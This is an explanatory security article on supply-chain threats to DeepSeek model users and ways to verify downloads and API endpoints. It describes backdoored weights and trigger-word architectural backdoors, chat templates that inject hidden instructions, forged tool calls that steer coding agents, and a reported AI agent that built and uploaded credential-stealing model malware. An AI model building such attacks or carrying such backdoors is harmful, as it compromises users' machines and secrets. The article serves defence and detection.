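# Backdoored AI Model Files and Fake DeepSeek API Tools: Threats and How to Detect Them

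## What can be tampered with between a model's maker and its user

People can use a large language model by downloading its files and running them on their own machines, or by sending it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers both options. It runs a paid API and publishes its models' weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model turns input into output. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model. With either option, other parties may stand between DeepSeek and the user, including sites that host files, companies and hobbyists who convert them, indexes of software packages, services that forward traffic, and resellers. Any of them can pass on something other than what DeepSeek made.

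DeepSeek assesses open-weight models separately from its online service. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), its December 2026 risk-management framework requires tests of open-weight candidates without the online service's safeguards, because downstream users may run them that way. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are risks of the model as DeepSeek releases it, so a good result doesn't show what someone has done to a copy afterwards.

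As of early December 2026, DeepSeek's current models are V4.1 Flash and the older V4 Pro. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September and upgraded it to V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October. API users reach it as `deepseek-flash` and V4 Pro as `deepseek-v4-pro`. In its September release note, DeepSeek (2026) announced that all V4 Pro requests would go to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, but its *Change Log* (2026) records that the company then kept V4 Pro running because users asked for it.

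### What a download contains

A developer who wants to run V4.1 Flash on an employer's servers can download the files from a repository under DeepSeek's own account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files total about 511 GB, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the serving program vLLM, and nearly all of that is weights. The rest includes a configuration file, which describes the model's architecture, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.

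DeepSeek's V4 Pro repository lists dozens of weight files of 13.9 GB each and a handful of other files between 170 bytes and 13.1 kB. The download is so large that nobody would notice from its size if one of the small files had changed.

The risk of opening a weight file depends on its format. Pickle, a Python storage format, can run code when a program opens the file. Safetensors, which DeepSeek uses for V4 Pro, stores only tensors (arrays of numbers) and descriptive data, with no code to run on loading. GGUF, common for running models locally, stores weights, settings and a chat template in one file. A malicious model file is a download that carries harmful code or instructions outside the weights. The security firm ReversingLabs found two on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's machine. Hugging Face's own scanning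 had flagged neither, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

A model receives a conversation as one continuous string. The chat template, a small program that ships with the model and that most users never see, builds this string. DeepSeek's guide to the V4 format gives an example with the system instruction "You are a helpful assistant." and the question "What is 2+2?". The encoder puts one marker at the very beginning, another before the user's words, and two more after them to open the assistant's turn and its reasoning. Whoever writes the template can make it add a sentence of their own, which the model will receive along with everything the user typed.

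DeepSeek's recent releases do not include a template in Jinja, the usual template language for this job. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model card offers a folder of Python scripts instead, so a developer who follows the card runs code from the repository, even though the weights are in a format that runs no code. vLLM has its own setting that handles the encoding for V4.1 Flash. Unsloth, which republishes models in forms that smaller machines can run, supplies a Jinja template with its conversion of the earlier V4 Flash. Its *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* reports a test on more than 4,000 conversations for equivalence with the official baseline. The template is useful, but it means that a program DeepSeek did not write determines what text the model reads in this copy, which was downloaded 31,895 times in a month.

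A developer may also use a version of the model that someone else has fine-tuned, or trained further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can produce a complete new set of weights or a LoRA adapter, a small file of weights added to the original model. Either can introduce behaviour that the original did not have.

### What an API call contains

vLLM's guide puts the minimum for V4.1 Flash at 614 GB of graphics memory, and suppose the developer's employer will not pay for that. The API is the alternative. It starts with a client package, a software library that a developer installs to call a model's API. DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API* has the developer install the package of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and then set two values. One is the endpoint, the internet address to which the program sends its requests. The other is the key, a secret string that identifies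 the paying account and that works just as well for a thief.

The program then sends a prompt and gets an answer. DeepSeek's API is stateless, meaning it does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so the program has to send the history again each time. Anyone who intercepts a single request late in a conversation can therefore read most of that conversation.

Some model answers contain tool calls, which are structured instructions that an agent program carries out, such as running a command. DeepSeek's *Tool Calls* gives the example of a user asking about the weather in Hangzhou. The model returns the name of a weather function with "Hangzhou" as its argument, the developer's program runs the function and sends back 24°C, and the model puts the result into a sentence. DeepSeek points out that the model itself executes nothing. The developer's program does, so a forged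 tool call would do its damage there. A forged weather lookup would do little harm, but a coding agent edits files and runs commands in response to tool calls, so anyone who can change the answer on its way back can choose the command.

A tool call in a request's history did not necessarily come from the model. DeepSeek's Chat Completion interface lets the client insert its own calls into the history. It checks that each call has a matching result, but not that the model generated the call.

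### Why DeepSeek is easy to imitate

DeepSeek's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which much of the industry has copied, and in Anthropic's, so DeepSeek's examples use these two competitors' client packages. A developer can switch a program from one service to another by changing the address, the key and usually the model name. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code* explains how to do this with Anthropic's coding agent by setting a few environment variables, after which the agent sends its work to DeepSeek.

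Other services can also accept requests in the OpenAI format. DeepInfra, a hosting company, serves DeepSeek models to the ordinary OpenAI client at its own address. Cloudflare runs an API router, a service that forwards requests from user to provider and can read them in plain text. To send DeepSeek traffic through it, a developer changes the address and keeps the same DeepSeek key. Both companies are open about what they do, but a dishonest service needs only an address and free software that accepts the format.

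In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, which are resellers that claim to serve a named model without documenting where their answers come from. Of the 17 they identified, 11 ran on open-source relay software that gives many providers' models a single OpenAI-style interface. In customers' code, they looked for repositories that had replaced the official API address but kept the official model name.

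The model name in a request is weak evidence of which model answers it. For example, DeepSeek's Anthropic-format endpoint routes requests for any model whose name begins with `claude-opus` to V4 Pro without returning an error, and routes other Claude names to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek documents this mapping and offers it so that existing tools keep working. A reseller that swaps in a cheaper model is technically doing the same thing without telling the customer.

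DeepSeek released the V4 weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and republish them. Respectable organisations do so, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, which published *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4* (2026). Individual users also copy entire DeepSeek repositories to their own accounts. The originals are so large that many people have little choice but to download a reduced copy or rent access to one that somebody else runs. A repository with "DeepSeek" in its title and an unfamiliar account name in front of it is therefore normal, and is not a warning sign by itself.

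Names and addresses also change often enough to make odd ones look plausible. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would retire its two long-standing API names, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner`, in three months. In December 2025 it served one experimental model from a temporary address that included its expiry date, which a cautious user would take for a fake. Attackers have exploited this confusion, for instance by publishing fake DeepSeek packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Users who follow DeepSeek's own guides for the OpenAI and Anthropic formats don't need a package with DeepSeek's name on it.

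### Six entry points

A threat model describes what an attacker could do and from what position. For a DeepSeek user, it has six entries. The first three concern downloaded files, and the last three concern the API.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | When the harm occurs | What the victim loses | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code run on loading | A model file or script that the user downloads | When a program opens the file or runs the script | The machine, with its data and keys | Identify the file format and scan before opening |
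| Altered chat template | The template in a GGUF file or repository | During conversations, all of them or selected ones | Answers free of outside instructions | Read the template and compare it with the publisher's encoding |
| Backdoored weights | The training, or a modified copy or adapter | When the trigger appears in the input | Correct behaviour at a moment the attacker chose | Confirm who published the weights, then scan them |
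| Fake client package | A plausible name on a package index | On installation or first use | Keys and other secrets on the developer's machine | Check the exact package name and its publisher before installing |
| Tampering router | A service through which requests pass | While a request or an answer is in transit | Prompts and keys; with an agent, possibly the machine | Check which address the program uses and who runs it |
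| Substituted model | The endpoint that answers | On any request, perhaps only some | The quality paid for, and the validity of any results | Compare the endpoint's answers with the official API's |

Malicious code in a model file or a fake client package can do its damage before the model produces any output, so testing the model's answers after installation can be too late. Backdoored weights, by contrast, do no harm until someone gives the model an input that triggers the backdoor, which could be a year after the download.

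The entries also differ in how much effort they take. Training a backdoor into a model requires skill and computing power, but an attacker can redirect an agent by changing one line in a settings file or publishing a tutorial with the wrong address for people to copy.

The risks of downloading a model and using an API overlap. Unsloth's instructions for running its V4 Flash files include starting a local server that imitates OpenAI's interface, so a user who never contacts an outside API may still install a client package to connect to the server. A hosting company's customers are as exposed to backdoored weights as people who download them, because the company itself downloaded or converted the weights it runs. The customers can't inspect the files or where they came from.

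### Tampering with code and poisoning weights

In a post on its backdoor detection research, Microsoft notes that an attacker can tamper with either a language model's weights or the code that runs them. Tampering with the code is a form of ordinary malware. The attacker hides instructions in a model file or its metadata, and loading the model executes them. Microsoft recommends traditional security tools against this, starting with malware scanning.

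Model poisoning changes a model's weights, not its code. The attacker trains or edits the weights so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, and then does what the attacker chose. A trigger is the input or condition that activates a backdoor, and weights altered in this way are called backdoored weights. Microsoft gives an example from work at Anthropic, in which a model acted normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker word.

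A malware scanner cannot detect a backdoor in a model's weights, even with better malware signatures. The scanner searches a file for instructions that a computer would execute, such as a call that opens a network connection, and backdoored weights contain none. They are arrays of numbers in the same format as clean weights and can be exactly the same size. Training spreads the harmful rule across those numbers. The safetensors format does not help either, because it removes the code but leaves the numbers unchanged, including any backdoor. Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers from the weights, but it needs the model files, so an API customer cannot use it.

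Chat templates don't fit this division well. A template is code, but a malicious one can manipulate the model's answers by adding text to the prompt, without attacking the computer. The weights are clean in that case, and a scanner that looks for system commands may find nothing wrong.

### Three questions that users confuse

People who ask whether a DeepSeek download is "safe" tend to mean one of three things, and it is easy to mistake a yes to one for a yes to all three.

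*Is this the publisher's file?* Unsloth's conversion of a DeepSeek model is expected to fail this check, because conversion rewrites the files and they no longer match DeepSeek's byte for byte. Failing doesn't prove the files are harmful. Passing shows only that the user has what DeepSeek published, including any problem introduced in DeepSeek's own training.

*Is the file safe to open?* This question is about harm to the computer, and the answer depends on the file's format and on any code in the repository. A stranger's safetensors file can be safe to open and still contain backdoored weights. A pickle file from an honest researcher's stolen account may run an attacker's code as soon as a program loads it.

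*Does the model behave as described?* This is the only question about the model's answers, and it is the hardest because differences in behaviour have many innocent causes. DeepSeek's October update raised V4.1 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3, so two genuine copies of "V4.1 Flash" can perform quite differently. The same copy can also behave differently under different settings. According to vLLM, DeepSeek's API sets "high" reasoning effort to level 75, while the open-source encoder sets it to level 50. A developer who chose "high" would therefore see weaker answers when running the model locally, even if nobody had tampered with it.

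API users face the same questions with less evidence. They can check whose address they are calling and which package they installed, but they have to judge the model from its answers because they cannot examine the weights behind the endpoint. One way to do this is fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on 24 shadow endpoints, almost half of the endpoints failed the test.

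## Confirming who published a model file

To check whether a download really came from DeepSeek, a developer should find the company's account through its official website, record the exact version of the repository, compare the files' hashes (short codes computed from their contents) with the published ones, verify a digital signature if there is one, and store the approved copy internally. The developer should follow this order because matching a hash on an impostor's page only confirms an intact copy of the impostor's file. None of these steps involves loading the model, so the developer can finish them before any code in the download runs.

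### Finding the publisher's account

Model names on Hugging Face give the account first and the model second. DeepSeek's account is `deepseek-ai`, so its V4 Pro is `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro`. On 24 April 2026 somebody uploaded `anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro`. The matching model name is no evidence of who published it, because account holders can call their models anything. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) lists it among six repositories from the `anthfu` account that contained a malicious loader script. A developer who follows a link from DeepSeek's website or API documentation will reach the right account, but a search result or a stranger's tutorial might lead to `anthfu`.

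HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found the six while investigating a far more successful fake. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the genuine repository was `openai/privacy-filter` and the fake was `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The fake repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts.

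The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had usernames that fit one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits.

Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, all posing as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The campaign began in September 2026 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained no model, only a script that installed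 a cryptocurrency miner. Pluto cautions that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope deleted the first accounts behind the fakes after complaints, but the attacker published 19 more repositories within days. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the account behind a fake version of Meta's Llama model in November returned under a new name five hours after it was removed. Lists of known bad accounts go out of date quickly, whereas starting from the publisher's website works even if nobody has reported the impostor yet.

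Sometimes the account name is right but its owner has changed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. Software that still requests the old model by name then receives whatever the new owner uploads under that name. If the old owner deleted everything, users may notice because their downloads fail until someone takes over the name. If the old owner first transferred its models to another account, users get no such warning, because Hugging Face redirects requests to that account until somebody re-registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title.

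Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. On each, it found models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. It then registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. Both platforms deployed the model, which gave Unit 42 access to the hosting environment. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, but Unit 42 also found reusable names in the code of thousands of open-source projects. DeepSeek's own account is active, so DeepSeek users are more exposed through old fine-tuned versions and conversions by people who have since left Hugging Face.

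### Recording the revision

Hugging Face repositories use Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Each saved state, or revision, has a 40-character commit ID, and the name `main` refers to the newest revision. A program that requests `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro` without specifying a revision gets `main`, whose files may have changed since the developer examined them. Unit 42 recommends pinning, which means putting the commit ID in the loading program's `revision` setting.

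Many changes to a repository are honest updates, but an attacker can also wait until it has attracted users before making a malicious change. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an attacker who made a model's chat template malicious after uploading the model.

Pinning also protects against reused account names. Git calculates the commit ID from the repository's contents and history, so in practice a new owner can't attach the old ID to different files. The pinned download either fails or, if the new owner copied the old history, returns the original files. Pinning doesn't protect a developer who originally chose the wrong account, because each download returns the same malware.

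### Comparing hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, which Hugging Face uses for large files, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given one, so a developer can treat two files with the same SHA-256 hash as identical.

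For V4 Pro, the developer calculates the hash of each weight file and compares it with the hash Hugging Face lists for that file at the pinned revision. The small files, including the Python scripts, also need checking, and Git does this with its own hashes when it clones a repository.

The tool that calculates the hashes should not come from the download. In the Privacy Filter fake, the attacker named the malicious function `_verify_checksum_integrity()`. It turned off the security check on internet connections, then fetched and ran a command from the attacker, but it did not verify anything.

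A matching hash proves only that the developer has the same file that produced the published hash, so the result is only as trustworthy as the page that lists it. Someone who took over DeepSeek's account could replace a file, and Hugging Face would list the new file's hash. Someone who broke into Hugging Face might change both the file and its hash. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked the company earlier in 2026. A hash from a separate source is therefore better evidence. It could come from the publisher's own site, its account on another hub, or a colleague's record of the same revision from months earlier.

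Hashes can also identify a file already known to be malicious. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports a model on Ollama, a service for running models locally, whose SHA-256 hash matched that of one of the malicious files in Düzgün's analysis. KIberblick found the match using Ollama's list of the model's files, without downloading the model. Hugging Face had disabled the original by then, but Ollama still offered the copy, which had 173 downloads. Not finding a match is much weaker evidence, because an attacker can change one byte of a file to get a new hash.

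### Verifying a signature

A digital signature connects a hash to whoever signed it. The signer has two mathematically related keys, one private and one public. The signer uses the private key to sign the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but can't use that key to make a new signature. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, though that person could be a thief who stole the key.

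A model consists of many files, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, covers them all with one signature. Its software writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of each file, and the signer signs the manifest. If a listed file later changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

Users also need to know whose key they are checking. With Sigstore, a signer can log in through an identity provider, a service that confirms who holds an account, and obtain a certificate that links the account to a temporary key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signature is bundled with the certificate or public key, and outsiders can check it using a public log. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the expected signer and identity provider.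 Without these, the check would mean little. The owner of `anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro` could have signed the fake correctly, and a check for `anthfu`'s signature would have passed.

A valid DeepSeek signature on V4 Pro would show that DeepSeek signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. The weights could still contain a backdoor introduced during training, before DeepSeek signed them.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, and leaving templates and configuration open to change. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies all of it when running the model, but according to the paper, publishers on open model hubs rarely sign whole releases.

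Tools for confirming who published a model file have been available since 2025. In April of that year, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released signing software that works with models of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). A common specification followed in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's data-science platform Kaggle has also integrated the specification.

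There doesn't seem to be a public count of signed models, on Hugging Face or elsewhere. Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes enforcement at download as still manual, although one Sigstore add-on can verify a model before it starts on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. A missing signature on a DeepSeek repository is not in itself suspicious, but a developer who finds none will have to rely on the account, the revision and the hashes.

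### Checking a compressed copy

The reduced copies that many people run are usually quantized, which means they store most weights with fewer bits. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that model makers typically publish full-precision weights and leave quantization to others. The GGUF format accounted for about 89.5% of quantized releases on Hugging Face in April 2026. Suppose the developer gives up on V4 Pro and chooses Unsloth's GGUF conversion of the smaller V4 Flash. DeepSeek's hashes can't be used to check the converted files, because conversion rewrites them.

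The developer can follow the same procedure with Unsloth as the publisher, starting from Unsloth's website. That would show that the file came from Unsloth, but not that Unsloth made it faithfully from DeepSeek's weights. A signature wouldn't prove that either, because a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored copy (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*).

To check the conversion itself, someone has to repeat it from the original weights and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai checked whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained suitable files. For 148 of these, they could obtain the source weights and any calibration data, which the quantizer uses to estimate which weights matter most. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, so none met the study's standard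 for independent verification.

The researchers then attempted the conversion for four repositories from one publisher. Using only what the model pages disclosed, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. Two missing details explained most of the trouble:

- **The recipe.** Converters compress some parts of a model less than others, and the label "Q4_K_M" on a file does not fully determine which.
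- **A compiler setting.** It controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale that the quantizer picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes.

With both details, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers. Four of the eight were less compressed. The one failure came from an older release of the conversion software. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, so rebuilding a DeepSeek model may not go as smoothly.

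A rebuild that almost matches the published model file does not rule out tampering. In one of Liu and Tsai's comparisons, two untampered builds differed in 0.22% of the weights, and a statistical test could tell such differences from random tampering once the tampering affected about 0.2% of weights. But the test missed a targeted change, in which the researchers slightly adjusted the numbers that represent a single token and made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

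A file that exactly matches its rebuild may still be harmful, because an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that misbehave only after compression. Rebuilding from those weights reproduces the harmful file. The developer therefore needs to confirm that the conversion started from DeepSeek's own weights.

An organisation with enough storage can download DeepSeek's files, check them and do the compression itself, so that it doesn't depend on a converter. Everyone else is better off with a converter who publishes the software version, recipe, build settings and calibration file, because outsiders then have a chance of catching a bad conversion. The calibration file has to be the original. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

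### Storing the approved copy

Unit 42 recommends that organisations with sensitive systems scan and verify a model, then copy it to storage they control. Their machines can load that copy, so a new upload or a change of account owner on Hugging Face does not affect them.

The copy needs a record of where it came from, much as a lockfile records the exact versions of software packages. Security teams call a list of a product's components a bill of materials. One format, CycloneDX, has a version for machine learning called ML-BOM. Liu and Tsai found that neither ML-BOM nor the other specifications they examined required the calibration file as an input to the compression, or enough about the build environment to recreate it. A developer who wants a conversion to be checkable later has to add these details. For the two DeepSeek downloads, the record could look like this:

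| Entry | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | Unsloth's V4 Flash conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, through DeepSeek's website | Unsloth's account, through Unsloth's website |
| Revision | Full commit ID | Full commit ID, and that of the DeepSeek release behind it |
| Hashes | All files, including scripts and configuration | All files, and the calibration file if Unsloth used one |
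| Signature | Signer and identity provider, or "none" | Signer and identity provider, or "none" |
| Conversion | None | Software version, recipe, compiler settings and processor type |

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has published voluntary guidance on model signing for people who produce or use models. It includes maturity levels for adopting the practice.

The organisation also has to update the record when it changes a model itself. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature. If the developer fine-tunes the approved V4 Pro, DeepSeek's hashes will not match the new weights, so the organisation has to sign those weights as their publisher.

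## Checking a model file for code that runs on loading

A model from a known publisher can still be unsafe to open, and many people want to try models from publishers they have never heard of. Before loading a model, a developer can check the format of its weight files, any Python code that comes with them, and the version of the library that will load them.

### How a pickle file runs code

Python's pickle module saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. To save the date 5 December 2026, for example, it writes the name `datetime.date`, four bytes that hold the year, month and day, and an instruction to call `datetime.date` with those bytes. A program that opens the file makes that call and gets the date back. PyTorch, the library that most model developers use, saves weights in much the same way. A program that loads a PyTorch file calls a rebuilding function once for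 each tensor in the model.

A pickle file can call any function that Python can import, from harmless ones such as `datetime.date` to ones that start other programs or pass commands to the operating system. ReversingLabs explains that Python carries out the file's instructions one by one as it reads them. The attacker's command may already have run by the time the developer sees a loaded model or an error message.

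Hugging Face warns in its documentation that pickle files can run code when loaded. According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face considered banning pickle files or doing nothing, but decided to allow and scan them.

### Forbidden and permitted functions

A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without running them. Python includes a module, `pickletools`, that prints these instructions as text. The scanner collects the names of the functions the file would call, and then needs a rule for deciding which are acceptable.

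Picklescan, the tool that Hugging Face uses, marks a file as unsafe if it calls any function on a list of forbidden ones. Somebody has to think of every dangerous function in advance, which is hard because Python's own library is large and a machine that runs AI models usually has many other packages installed. A harmless-looking function in any of these might run other code as a side effect. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions that could do this and were missing from Picklescan's list.

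A program can instead use a list of permitted functions. Rebuilding weights takes only a few functions, so the program accepts those and refuses all others, including ones that no security researcher has examined. PyTorch's loader does this when `weights_only` is `True`, the default since version 2.6.

This approach causes more false alarms. Some harmless files, especially checkpoints saved in the middle of training, contain Python objects besides the weights, and the loader rejects them. ReversingLabs cautions that code in a pickle file doesn't always mean bad intent, and recommends that publishers document any such code and keep it apart from the weights. A developer who gets an error can look up the function that caused it and add only that function to PyTorch's list. Turning off `weights_only` also removes the error, but it brings back the risk that the file will run malicious code on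 loading.

A separate scanner may interpret a file differently from Python and pass one whose code Python then runs. `weights_only` also avoids this problem, because the program that reads the file applies the permitted list.

### Two cases that scanners missed

Because of such a difference, Picklescan missed the two malicious models that ReversingLabs reported in February 2025. It couldn't process the files properly, so it didn't flag the code near the beginning of each. ReversingLabs reproduced the problem with a harmless file that only wrote some text to disk. Picklescan gave an error but no warning about a dangerous function. Python also gave an error, but only after it had written the text. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of hearing about them and improved Picklescan.

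The models had probably been public for more than eight months by then, judging from screenshots examined in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. It isn't clear how dangerous they were in practice. Neither imitated a popular model, and PyTorch's ordinary loading function could not open them, so ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new method. JFrog, another security company, had earlier found models with similar names. It noted that researchers who upload demonstrations usually avoid causing harm, but those models gave an outsider control of the victim's machine.

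The second case was a more direct attempt to fool users. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository called `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, which appeared on 27 March 2026 and was presented as a Qwen2 model. Its only "weight file" was a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The repository stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads. When it was reported, each scanner on Hugging Face showed either "No issue" or "Queued".

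It was possible to see without a scanner that something was wrong with this file. Its configuration described a language model with 24 layers, which the advisory estimated would need about 300 MB of weights, roughly 30,000 times as much as the repository contained. Anyone can make this comparison from the list of files before downloading them. A fake of this kind would be even more obvious if it claimed to be a model as large as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But the size check only detects fakes that don't include a model. A copy of V4 Pro's real weights with a small malicious script added would pass it.

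In both cases, a developer would have been wrong to take the lack of a warning as approval. A scan that ended in an error or never started provides no evidence of whether the file is safe, so the developer should treat the file as unscanned.

### What safetensors leaves in place

A safetensors file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file is the tensors' numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader only has to copy numbers into memory. An attacker might still find a bug in the program that reads the header, as attackers have done with image viewers. An attacker using a pickle file doesn't need a bug, because the pickle format allows a file to call functions when it is loaded.

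Safetensors makes only the weight files safe to open. The same repository can contain Python files, which attackers commonly get developers to run in one of two ways. The first is to include instructions to run them, as in the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found. Following those instructions was dangerous whatever the format of the weights.

Loading a model can also run custom code supplied by its publisher. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many developers use to load language models, includes code for the common architectures. If a model has an unusual design, its publisher can supply the missing code as Python files. The `auto_map` entry in the model's configuration specifies which files to use. The library should run them only if the developer has set `trust_remote_code=True`. Once running, the code can do anything the developer's own programs can do, such as reading files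 and using stored passwords.

A request for this setting is weak evidence of an attack. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) notes that models with custom architectures, including some from Microsoft and Salesforce, usually request it. Developers who work with new models therefore get used to switching it on.

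### The AI agent that stole its own keys

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported in *The Agent That Robbed Itself* that the fake Llama model carried an attack in its custom model code. According to ThreatRoundup, a new Hugging Face account had published the model that day as `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. Its `auto_map` entry pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would run before the library read any weights. The attacker also put the same code into two pickle files and tried a third route through the chat template.

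The code searched for secrets in environment variables, the settings a system passes to its programs, which often include passwords and API keys. It also looked for the token that lets a program control parts of a Kubernetes system. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A server that loads models usually has permission to contact Hugging Face, so a firewall that blocks only unfamiliar addresses would allow the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

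JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, called ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the model on its own machine. The code worked as intended and published the operator's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The leak showed that ARTEX was also running a phishing server, but JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

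The attacker returned under the account's new name and published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which contained no weights, so a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning. The code looked for folders and databases that seem to belong to one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories on the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the attacker had received data from a real victim.

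Ordinary settings would have stopped most of this. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the two pickle files by default, and the Python files run only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. The case is little guide to how much damage AI agents can do with malicious models, since the only known victim was the attacker. It does suggest that such attacks now take little effort to produce. The account tested variants of its method in nine other repositories between the two fake models.

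### How well people spot a backdoor in model code

The usual advice is to read custom code before running it. This works best against code that clearly doesn't belong in a model, such as a command that uploads environment variables. Briglia and colleagues planted a backdoor that is harder to spot, in the code that defines a model's architecture. When a chosen trigger word appears in the input, the code shifts the model's internal calculations towards the attacker's goal. In one experiment, the backdoor made Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, refuse every question containing the trigger in both test sets. Its accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed the same.

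As with backdoored weights, a scanner that looks for dangerous function calls won't find this code, because it consists of the same kind of arithmetic as the rest of the model.

To test whether people could detect the backdoors, the researchers recruited 14 machine learning practitioners: ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. Each received four files: clean and backdoored versions of the code for Qwen3-VL and for BLIP, a model that matches images with text. The backdoor changed about 1–1.5% of each file.

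The researchers first gave participants 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred for each model, without mentioning security. Nobody noticed a backdoor, and most chose the backdoored version (eight of the 14 for Qwen3-VL and ten for BLIP) for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features. The researchers then warned participants that the files might contain a backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found it in the Qwen3-VL code, and nobody found it in the BLIP code. Several people marked harmless lines as suspicious.

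| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Found the Qwen3-VL backdoor | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Found the BLIP backdoor | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

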